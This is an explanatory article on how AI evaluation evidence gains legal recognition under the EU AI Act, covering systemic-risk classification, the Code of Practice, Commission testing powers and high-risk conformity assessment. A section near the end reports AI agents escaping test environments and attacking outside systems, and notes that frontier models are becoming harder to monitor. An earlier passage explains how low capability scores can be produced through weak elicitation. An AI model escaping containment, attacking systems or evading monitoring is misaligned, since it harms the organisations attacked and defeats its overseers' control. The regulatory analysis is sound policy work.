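# How AI evaluation evidence gains regulatory recognition under the EU AI Act and frontier safety frameworks

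## What it means for a regulator to recognise an evaluation

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission can compel them to hand over the results. One example is Muse Glimmer, which Meta released eight days later. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes a model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a licence that lets anyone download it, change it and build on it. The accompanying data sheet, Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates the model's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower, which means Meta reports no serious ability to help with chemical or biological weapons.

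Whether that finding entitles Meta to anything is a separate legal question. An authority might give the finding no weight, or it might ask fewer follow-up questions or check back less often. At most, the law might treat the model as compliant unless an authority shows otherwise, which is called a presumption of conformity. Regulatory recognition means any legal or supervisory effect that an authority gives to evidence.

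The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, provides both strong and mild forms of recognition. A developer that follows a harmonised standard (a European technical standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal) gets a presumption of conformity with the requirements the standard covers. The rules on regulatory sandboxes provide a milder form. In a sandbox, a developer tries out a product under an authority's supervision and receives a report on the results. The report does not itself establish conformity, but under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), other authorities and certifiers must take it "positively into account" to speed up their own checks to a reasonable extent.

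### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) counts eight evaluation methods in the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code). The ones a newcomer needs to know are benchmarks, red-teaming and human uplift studies.

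A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers score in the same way for every model. A biological weapons benchmark might consist of several hundred questions about laboratory problems in virology. Benchmarks are cheap to run and easy to repeat, so developers run many of them.

In red-teaming, which the Act calls adversarial testing, people act as attackers. They rephrase a forbidden request, split it into harmless-looking parts or invent a cover story, and record whether the model complies. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a week of failed attempts is much weaker evidence that there is none, because the next team may be more skilled or more patient.

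A human uplift study measures how much a model helps people perform a task. Researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups, one with the model and the internet and the other with only the internet. Both attempt the same task, usually a harmless stand-in for the dangerous one. If 30 of 100 people succeed with the model and 25 of 100 without it, the uplift is five percentage points, and the researchers must work out whether a gap of that size could be due to chance. Such studies are slow and expensive, but they come closer than benchmarks to measuring what an authority worries about.

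Any of these tests can be run by the developer's own staff or by an independent external evaluator, which is an organisation outside the developer and free of its influence. In an embedded evaluation, external evaluators have employee-like access to models, staff and documents over an extended period.

### Claim, evidence and decision

Much confusion about AI testing comes from failing to distinguish a developer's claim, the evidence for it, and the decision based on it. For example, a developer might claim that its model gives an untrained person no material help towards a biological weapon. The evidence might be that the model answers 40 per cent of a set of virology questions correctly, while trained virologists answer 60 per cent correctly. The decision is whether to release the model.

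The score supports the claim only if several assumptions hold. The score must reflect the model's knowledge rather than, say, a fault in the scoring software (internal validity). It must also hold outside the test, where people ask different questions for different reasons (external validity). The testers must have drawn out the model's full ability with suitable tools, prompts or extra training (elicitation). Finally, a model weaker than an expert must be of little use to a beginner. That last assumption looks doubtful, since a beginner can benefit from help that a virologist would find basic.

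The claim does not automatically determine the decision either. If the claim turns out to be false, a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. The same claim, backed by the same evidence, might therefore justify hosting a model but not releasing it for download.

Developers' documents sometimes separate evaluation evidence from the deployment decision. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, on another model in the same family, first compares the model's risk profile with the company's thresholds and then describes the governance process behind the decision to deploy. Meta claims only that the evidence from its tests "informed" the launch decision, which is probably accurate.

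Regulatory recognition concerns an authority's decision about whether a developer has met its legal duties and whether to demand more. This is separate from the decision to launch the product, which the authority does not make. An evaluation that fully convinces the company may still not bind the authority.

An authority can also recognise some parts of an evaluation without recognising the rest. It can approve a method without seeing any results, as happens with a harmonised standard. It can trust a laboratory but reject the conclusion a developer draws from the laboratory's figures. When a developer asks an authority to recognise its evaluation, it helps to ask whether the request covers the method, the laboratory, the conclusion, or more than one of these.

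### Models, systems and certificates

The AI Act treats models and systems differently. A model is a component, and according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which draws on the Act's recitals, it becomes a system once a developer adds further parts such as a user interface. For example, a chatbot and a program that ranks job applications are both systems, and the large language model inside them is a model.

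A general-purpose AI model (GPAI model) can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different products. The Act adds further duties for GPAI models with systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. A model falls into this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic calculations). According to a Commission statement reported by The Brussels Times (2026), the risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

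Unlike models with systemic risk, high-risk AI systems are classified by their use. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists examples such as software that sorts CVs for recruiters, credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, and AI in robot-assisted surgery. A model with systemic risk may be used in a harmless writing aid, and a high-risk hiring tool may run on a small, ordinary model. An evaluation finding about weapons provides almost no evidence of whether the hiring tool treats applicants fairly.

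The two classes also differ in what a developer must obtain before selling. The Act provides for no licence or certificate for GPAI models. The provider, the Act's term for the company that puts a model or system on the market, must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability criterion for systemic risk. It must then evaluate the model with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion. The articles on these duties that Osborne Clarke reproduces do not require the provider to wait for approval.

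A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements. Some of these systems need a certificate from a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated.

If Muse Glimmer falls outside the systemic-risk class and Meta's release meets the Act's conditions for open-source models, Meta does not have to draw up the technical documentation in which other providers record their evaluation results. If the model falls within the class, Meta loses that exemption and must evaluate the model to the required standard. Meta cannot use the rating to get a certificate for the model in either case, because the Act does not provide one.

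Product safety has older terms for these activities. To test a bicycle helmet, a laboratory straps it to a dummy head, drops it onto a steel anvil and measures how abruptly the head stops. An auditor visits the factory, reads the records and checks whether the staff follow the company's written procedures. A certification body compares the test reports and design documents with the standard for helmets and, if all is in order, attests that the helmet meets it. An accreditation body examines the laboratory or the certifier and attests that it is competent to do such work, but does not vouch for any helmet.

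The terms "testing" and "auditing" mean much the same for AI as they do elsewhere. A company that runs a virology benchmark is testing, and someone who checks whether the company followed its own release rules is auditing. But the AI Act has no certification for GPAI models, so a developer that advertised one as "certified under the AI Act" would be making a false claim.

### The AI Office, the Code and company frameworks

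The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises GPAI models. It alone enforces the Act's rules on them, and it is also responsible for guidelines and codes of practice (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). A panel of 60 independent experts supports its enforcement work. The Office can request information, demand access to a model to run its own evaluations, and require a provider to reduce a risk. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of global annual turnover, or have a model restricted or taken off the market. It is hard to predict how often it will use these powers. The Commission prefers to start with a "technical compliance dialogue", a continuing exchange with the company, and to use formal powers only where that does not suffice (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*). Much of the recognition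 or refusal of evaluations may therefore happen in private.

Providers of GPAI models may rely on the voluntary Code to demonstrate that they meet their duties, though it does not give them the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. The chapters on transparency and copyright cover GPAI models generally, while the Safety and Security chapter covers those with systemic risk. A company that has signed the Safety and Security chapter writes down how it will assess and control systemic risks. It then identifies the model's risks, analyses them with evaluations and other information, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards or hold the model back, and repeat the assessment. Before release, it sends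 the AI Office a Model Report with the evaluation results and its case that the risk is acceptable.

Frontier safety frameworks began as companies' own documents setting out which model capabilities require which safeguards. The Code calls the version its signatories must write a Safety and Security Framework. In May 2024, Google DeepMind became the third company to publish a framework (frontierrisk, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, 2026), and its fourth version followed in April 2026. The company identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and sets its thresholds at the smallest set of capabilities that would make each possible. When it releases a major model, it may publish the results against those thresholds. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons-related information, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful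 manipulation, and takes an exploratory approach to models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Managers deciding on a launch and officials in Brussels can therefore use the same test and reach different conclusions about it.

### The timetable

Dates under the Act are easy to get wrong because EU law separates entry into force from application. A regulation can be in force for years before an authority can enforce a particular duty in it, and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) avoids the phrase "in force" for that reason. For GPAI models there was a further gap of a year: the duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. The main dates, as they stand in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, are these:

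| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first prohibitions apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of GPAI providers apply |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement begins for GPAI models; transparency rules apply |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions apply, on AI that generates sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties apply for high-risk uses on the Act's own list (Annex III), such as hiring |
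| 2 August 2028 | Duties apply for high-risk AI inside products with their own EU safety rules (Annex I), such as medical devices |

GPAI models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, set the last two dates in the table. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. Without it, the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring would have applied six days later, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. The Omnibus did not change the dates for GPAI models. It also extended the AI Office's remit to certain AI systems, including those that a company builds on its own GPAI model.

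Recital 2 of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for conformity assessment. Companies were about to be required to prove compliance before anyone had settled what would count as proof or who would check it. The two European standards bodies in charge had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the updated edition of the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). One standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, while the rest were still in development. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for GPAI models.

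The EU's legislators set new dates that do not depend on when standards are published, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out. The high-risk duties will therefore apply in December 2027 even if the remaining standards are late again.

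## What evaluation evidence does in law for general-purpose models

A developer's test results can help determine its legal duties before it has sold anything. Article 51, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, classifies a GPAI model as having systemic risk if suitable technical tools, including benchmarks, show that it has high-impact capabilities. In practice, most classifications probably depend on the presumption that starts at 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

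A developer can calculate a model's training compute without testing the model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. A model with 30 billion parameters, the size of Muse Glimmer, would exceed the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations after about 56 trillion tokens. Developers plan training runs in advance, so they often know early that a model will exceed the threshold. Under Article 52, they have two weeks from when they know this to notify the Commission.

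### Arguing a model out of the class

The developer can contest the classification by submitting, with its notification, "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the arguments do not convince the Commission, the model keeps its classification. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof, and thin or ambiguous test results count against it.

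The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* of July 2025 call for evidence on whether the model matches the most advanced ones. Relevant evidence includes benchmark results, whether actual or forecast by the developer, and facts about the model's design and training. A company that used 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on a badly planned training run might succeed by showing that its model trails the leaders on a broad range of tests. It probably would not succeed if its model performed as well as the leaders but refused dangerous requests, since refusal does not remove the underlying ability.

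Developers usually want high capability scores to advertise, but in this procedure a low score helps them, and a tester can produce one simply by withholding tools or writing poor prompts. The Commission therefore has good reason to ask how hard the testers tried to get a high score. This use of test results can relieve a GPAI developer of more duties than any other use can, because if the Commission accepts the developer's arguments, none of Article 55 applies, including the duty to evaluate the model for systemic risk.

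The European Commission may also use evaluation evidence to designate a model below the compute threshold as having systemic risk, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models in that class. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII, which, as adopted in 2024, include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of business users. In its published answers on AI agents, the Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can determine whether it is designated. If an outside team showed that a model below the threshold could work unaided through long, complex tasks, the developer could therefore face unexpected duties.

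A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, and again six months after each refusal. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision, so repeating the original tests would not be enough. Article 52(5) gives this right to developers whose models the Commission designated on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It does not mention developers who tried to rebut the compute presumption and failed.

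### The duty to evaluate

Article 55(1) requires developers to evaluate models in the class to the state of the art, with "standardised" protocols and documented adversarial testing. A developer that never runs the tests breaches this duty even if its model turns out to be harmless. A bad result does not breach it. If a developer discovers that its model can help someone make a nerve agent, it has met the duty to evaluate, but must then reduce the risk under a separate part of the same article.

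There is no European standard for these tests, so "standardised" is most sensibly read as requiring the developer to fix and document its protocol well enough for another team to repeat it. What counts as "state of the art" changes over time. If every new model scores close to 100 per cent on a benchmark, the benchmark can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one, and a developer that relied on it last year may need a harder test this year. Article 55 sets no pass mark or minimum number of tests. The Code supplies much of the missing detail for companies that sign it.

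Article 53 also requires developers to keep technical documentation that covers the testing process and evaluation results, which the AI Office can obtain on request. For models with systemic risk, Annex XI requires the evaluation strategy, the criteria and metrics, and a description of any "internal and/or external" adversarial testing. That wording does not make clear whether developers must use external testers, an issue that arose in the Commission's first requests for information.

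### Three ways to show compliance

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) give developers the same three ways to show compliance. Article 53(4) covers the general duties of GPAI providers, such as documentation, and Article 55(2) covers the additional duties for models with systemic risk.

| Route | What the developer does | Legal effect | Available in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | Follows a standard cited in the Official Journal | Presumption of conformity with the duties the standard covers | No |
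| The Code | Signs the Code and carries out its commitments | May rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance | Yes |
| Other adequate means | Shows that its own methods meet the duties | The Commission assesses the methods | Yes |

No harmonised standard for general-purpose AI models exists, because the Commission has not asked the standards bodies to write one. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a future standard might create a presumption of compliance with only some of a developer's obligations. A standard on red-teaming, for example, would not create a presumption that the developer had protected its model against theft.

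Article 41 lets the Commission write common specifications as a substitute if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate. A developer that follows these specifications gets a presumption of conformity too. In the version adopted in 2024, the Commission must first have requested a standard. It has not done so for GPAI models, so this route is also unavailable.

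Developers can still choose between the Code and their own methods. Most of the large developers have signed the Code. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, also lists Microsoft as a signatory, and reports that Elon Musk's X signed only the safety and security chapter and that Meta signed none of it. For any model in the systemic-risk class, Meta must therefore persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

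### Does the Code give a presumption of conformity?

Adhering to the Code does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, is among those who have claimed that it does. It wrote that EU regulators will assume such a company complies, and described this "presumption of conformity" as a strong incentive to sign.

Article 53(4) shows that following the Code of Practice does not give providers a presumption of conformity. Providers "may rely on" a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published, whereas compliance with a harmonised standard "grants" them the presumption. Article 55(2) repeats this arrangement for systemic-risk duties. There would have been little reason to reserve the presumption for standards if the Code already carried it.

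The contrast within Articles 53 and 55 is a stronger argument against the claim that adherence to the Code gives a presumption of conformity than the Code's statement that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". Critics often cite that statement, but it would be true even if adherence did give a presumption, because an authority can rebut one.

Whether a test is covered by a harmonised standard or only by the Code would affect who has to prove what in a dispute. Suppose a developer tested its model for biological risk exactly as the Code prescribes, and the Commission still doubts the result. If a harmonised standard covered the test, the Commission would have to show that the developer had breached its duty. Under the Code, the developer offers its adherence as evidence, and the Commission decides how much weight to give it.

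CSET was still right that companies gain something by signing. In its announcement, carried in EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the Commission promised a "reduced burden and increased legal certainty" to signatories that keep their commitments. The Commission's page on the Code, copied in Sidley's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, more modestly describes the transparency and copyright chapters as "a way to demonstrate compliance".

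Signatories face a reduced burden because, under the July 2025 guidelines, the Commission intends to concentrate on whether they follow the Code. It expects other companies to explain how they comply, for instance by comparing their measures with the Code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The Code therefore gives a company's methods supervisory recognition, in that the Commission already knows the procedure and asks fewer questions about it, but the Commission can still reject the company's conclusion about a particular model.

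### How the Commission checks the evidence

Article 91 allows the Commission to demand the documentation that developers must keep and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Others can supply evidence too. Under Article 89, a business that builds a product on someone else's GPAI model can complain that the model's provider has broken the rules (Mondaq's note for companies). A well-supported complaint can lead the AI Office to open an inquiry. The Office has also set up a tool for whistleblowers.

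The Commission can also test a model itself, under conditions reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*. After consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states, the AI Office may evaluate a model to assess compliance if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel.

The Commission has no ground to evaluate a model for compliance if the developer's documents already give it enough information to assess compliance. It can still evaluate the model to investigate systemic risk, so even a developer with complete and convincing evidence may have to give the Commission's testers access to its model.

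*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, sets out the access that the European Commission can request for an evaluation. The access must suit the evaluation's purpose, but it can include the source code, the model's weights (its trained parameters), the computers that host it, the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs, and anything else that the developer's own employees can access.

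The developer may not impose technical limits that seriously hamper the tests. The Commission can require the developer to switch off logging of what the testers do. This is sensible because a developer that could read the test questions might train its next model on them.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, and whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can give reasons for objecting to an expert but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel directly, while other experts normally apply through a public call.

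The Commission may not have enough staff to use these powers often. A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that the AI Office had 145 employees, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had proposed another 38 posts, subject to the 2027 budget. By September it was also building secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German technology site Heise.

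The campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain point out in an open letter that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including evaluation results. Their complaint is fair, because unless the Commission can repeat at least some of the tests, it has to judge most evaluations by how well the developer has written them up.

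### Orders, commitments and fines

Article 93 gives the Commission the power to order risk reduction or take a model off the market. In the 2024 text, the Commission can demand risk reduction only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. A troubling result from the developer's own laboratory or a university does not meet that condition by itself, but it can prompt the Commission to run its own evaluation.

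The same article, as adopted, allows the Commission to order compliance with Articles 53 and 54 but does not mention Article 55. If a developer's safety tests were poor, the Commission could not use this power to order better ones. It would have to run its own evaluation, restrict the model or impose a fine. The omission may be just a drafting error, but it makes the Commission's own testing more important.

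During a structured dialogue (a formal exchange with the AI Office), a developer may also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can then settle the matter by making those commitments binding and declaring that there are no further grounds for action. This is the closest thing in the Act to an official statement that a GPAI model's developer has done enough.

Under the implementing regulation, the Commission may reopen a closed case if the developer breaks its commitments, if the earlier decision relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. Evaluation evidence that once satisfied the Commission can therefore lose its effect if someone finds a new way to use the model that significantly changes those risks.

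In urgent cases the Commission can act before it opens proceedings. It needs a prima facie finding of an infringement (one that holds on first examination) and a risk of serious damage, for example to health. It can then keep a model off the market while it investigates. The developer would need its evidence ready, since it might have little time to produce more.

Article 101 governs fines. The maximum is 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as the Swiss financial site cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million, so the percentage sets the maximum for the largest developers. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

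The Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, so a careful evaluation can be used against the developer that ran it. If the tests revealed a danger and managers released the model without safeguards, the test report is strong evidence that they knew. Testing less is also risky, because failing to evaluate a model with systemic risk is itself an infringement, and so is giving the Commission misleading information about the results.

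Article 101 requires the Commission, when it sets the amount of a fine, to take into account commitments made under the Code and any commitments it has made binding under Article 93. The article does not specify whether these commitments should raise or lower the fine, but under the July 2025 guidelines, adherence to the Code may be a mitigating factor. Signing the Code does not give a company immunity, and a company that signed it and then ignored it would be unlikely to get a reduction.

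Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply with evidence. It can act up to five years after the conduct, and a request for information restarts that period, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The outer limit is generally ten years, though court proceedings can extend it. A developer may therefore have to defend an evaluation long after retiring the model, which is a good reason to keep the raw data.

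### The first requests for information

The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026, on the 29th according to Mondaq and on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers in the EU, so he was well placed to know when the requests arrived.

Press reports rule out the later date. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that a Commission spokesman confirmed on 26 August that the requests had gone out. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had used the powers for the first time that week, which began on Monday 24 August (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

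The other date probably comes from a LinkedIn post. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) quotes a message that Virkkunen published about the requests on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. The questions covered copyright, summaries of training data, safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

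Sources also disagree about whether companies had to answer. Mondaq calls the requests legally binding. Mätzler notes that they were titled "Simple request for information", and elsewhere in EU law a company may usually ignore a simple request. Mondaq describes such a rule for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises under Article 75, where a company may ignore a simple request but can be fined if it answers with incorrect or misleading information.

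Article 91 obliges providers of GPAI models to supply the information the Commission requests, and a provider that fails to respond faces a fine under Article 101, according to Lawfare. The August requests were therefore binding despite their title. Part of the confusion over their status may come from Article 91, which requires the Commission to warn companies about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers but does not mention failure to respond, although Article 101 covers both.

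A binding request is still only a request. It does not open formal proceedings or imply that the company has done anything wrong.

### What the Commission asked about outside testers

According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists on 9 November that the Commission had asked how companies use external experts to test their models. She called such testing an obligation under the AI Act for very capable models.

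Her statement goes further than the Act. Article 55 requires adversarial testing but does not specify who must do it, and Annex XI accepts internal testing, external testing or both. The Code adds the obligation to use independent external evaluators, with exceptions. The distinction has little practical effect for signatories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have promised to follow the Code.

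Whether the Act requires external testing could be decisive for Meta. Meta could argue that its own staff had tested a model thoroughly and that the Act requires nothing more. The Commission's best reply would be that external testing has become part of the state of the art, which Article 55 requires. That reading is plausible, but Virkkunen's remark to journalists does not establish it, and only the EU's courts can give a binding ruling.

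All the companies replied, and in November the AI Office was still analysing their replies. The Commission has not published the answers or said which external evaluations it found convincing, so other developers cannot yet learn from these cases what kind of evidence will satisfy it.

### From questions to possible proceedings

The requests followed a summer in which tests of AI models had caused harm. In July an autonomous agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests.

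The two companies had volunteered some documents about these incidents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Euronews as relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). If the report is accurate, it is a rare public sign of how the Office assesses developers' voluntary disclosures.

The Commission then asked more specific questions. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* dates them to 6 November, based on Virkkunen's account. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which of them had occurred in Europe, which models were responsible, and how the companies had changed their practices. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

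Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes seemed not to know what their own agents were doing. This is a serious problem for anyone relying on their evidence, because a developer cannot give a regulator a reliable account of a test if it did not notice that the model had left the test environment.

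Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. The sources date the Commission's questions about the incidents to October, some weeks earlier than Virkkunen did. On the record, a spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

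*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers contest whether the Act applies to the incidents at all. The main obstacle to any case is Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI and Anthropic could reply that they meant to test in a closed environment and that the models got out by accident.

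The Commission's stronger argument is about the models that the companies then sold. A provider must assess the risks of a model it places on the EU market, and an escape during testing is highly relevant to that assessment even if the test itself was exempt. Bloomberg's sources suggest something similar, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. The argument would be much weaker for a model that never reached the European market.

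## How high-risk AI systems are assessed and certified

Annex III lists remote biometric identification as a high-risk use, and the duties for Annex III uses apply from December 2027. An example would be software that a company sells to football stadiums to compare arriving spectators' faces with photographs of people banned from the stadium. Annex III covers such software only where other EU and national law permits its use, and data protection law may well forbid a particular stadium from running it. Where the law permits it, the company must show that the software meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15.

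| Article | Subject | What it means for the stadium software |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Identify harms, such as stewards detaining the wrong person, reduce them, and test against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance |
| 10 | Data | Train and test on data that represent the people who will pass the cameras |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Record the design, the data, the tests and their results |
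| 12 | Logging | Record each period of use, the database searched, the images that produced a match and who checked them |
| 13 | Information for users | State the accuracy and known limits in the instructions |
| 14 | Human oversight | Enable two competent people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an "appropriate" level of each and keep it up |

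### From test results to the CE mark

Test results enter the legal process through the technical documentation. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) explains that the provider must list its accuracy metrics, justify them for the system in question, and state the expected accuracy both overall and for relevant groups of people. A company that reported only one average for all spectators would not meet this requirement, even if the average was high.

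The documentation then goes through the conformity assessment. If the system passes, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, in which it takes responsibility for compliance, and keeps the declaration for ten years. The provider also registers the system in an EU database and applies the CE mark itself, although shoppers often take the mark for an official seal of approval. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the mark and is the only visible sign of an outside check.

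National market surveillance authorities, which police products already on sale, can still intervene after a system has been assessed. Article 82 lets them demand corrective action for a system that complies with the Act but presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

### Self-assessment and assessment by a notified body

Most providers of Annex III systems do their own assessments, and nobody outside the company has to see the evidence before a system goes on sale. *Annex VI*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls this procedure internal control. The provider checks that its quality management system (its written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products) meets Article 17. It then compares the technical documentation with the requirements and confirms that the development process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation.

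Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It can obtain full access to the training and test data where its task requires it, and it can demand more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can inspect the trained model only after other reasonable means have failed. A notified body that is satisfied with the provider's test results can rely on them, so a certificate does not prove that an outsider repeated the tests.

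Which procedure applies depends on the kind of system, under the rules in the European Commission's *Article 43* and the amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus:

| System | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Biometric system whose provider fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider chooses internal control or a notified body |
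| Biometric system whose provider does not, or for which neither exists | Notified body |
| Other uses in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | Internal control |
| AI in products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and toys | The procedure in the product's own law, which must also cover the AI requirements |

The stadium company will need a notified body unless harmonised standards or common specifications cover the requirements by the time it seeks assessment. Finished standards could therefore reduce outside scrutiny of biometric systems, because providers that followed them could assess their own systems. This reduction is defensible if the standards specify exactly what a provider must prove, but much less so if they let the provider decide.

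A market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body when police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions will use the software. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other uses in Annex III, such as hiring. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

Manufacturers of products in Section A of Annex I can avoid assessment by a notified body only if the product's own law allows it and they apply harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. If AI standards are missing, a manufacturer may therefore need an outside assessment that its product would not otherwise require. The Omnibus removed machinery from this part of the Act, and the Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by August 2028.

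### How notified bodies are designated and supervised

A laboratory or certification company that wants to become a notified body applies to its country's notifying authority. The applicant must be independent of the providers it assesses and of their competitors, and the people who carry out assessments may not help design, market or use high-risk AI systems. It also needs permanent staff with experience of the relevant kinds of AI and data. It can prove its competence through accreditation or with other documents. The Commission and the other member states can object to the designation within two weeks if the applicant is accredited, and within two months if it is not.

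A notified body can certify only the types of AI system its designation covers, and the Omnibus introduced a list of codes for these types. To assess the stadium software, a notified body would need code AIB 0201, for remote biometric identification, and probably AIH 0204, for systems that process images and video. Generative AI, including systems built on GPAI models, has a separate code, and AI agents fall under a code for emerging technologies.

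The Commission publishes a list of notified bodies and their permitted activities, so providers can check who can assess their systems. To increase capacity, the Omnibus temporarily allows organisations that already assess products such as medical devices to assess the AI in them. Their earlier designation must have included checks of their independence and competence, and they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, six months before the duties for AI in such products apply.

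The AI Office supervises many biometric systems that companies build on their own GPAI models. The Commission is responsible for any outside assessment of the systems the office supervises, but it must delegate the work to a notified body. The notified body acts on the Commission's behalf, and the provider pays it. If it does the work badly, the Commission can withdraw the delegation immediately. A frontier developer could therefore need a certificate for a face recognition product but not for the model inside it.

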